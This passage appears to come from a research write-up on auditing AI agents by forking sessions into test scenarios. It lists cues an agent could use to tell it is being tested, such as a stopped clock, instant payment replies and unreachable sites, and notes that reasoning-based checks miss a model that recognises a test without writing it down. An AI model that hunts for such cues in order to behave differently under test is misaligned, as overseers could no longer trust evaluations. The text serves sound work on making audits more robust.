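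The evidence is weaker for forks of agents. The figures come from single replies in a chat, while an agent that works for hours can examine its surroundings. It might notice that the clock has stopped, that the payment provider answers instantly, or that a website it used yesterday is unreachable. Newer models may also be better at noticing such signs. The second and third measures depend on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognised the test but didn't write that down.

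The situation the auditor presents can also suggest to the agent that it is being tested. The next real email looks like ordinary work, but a forged approval that arrives just after the fork begins may look planted. The auditor could write the forgery in the style of real approvals, mix the forks' transcripts with genuine ones, and have a separate model try to identify the tests. If it can, the auditor should remove the clues and run the forks again.
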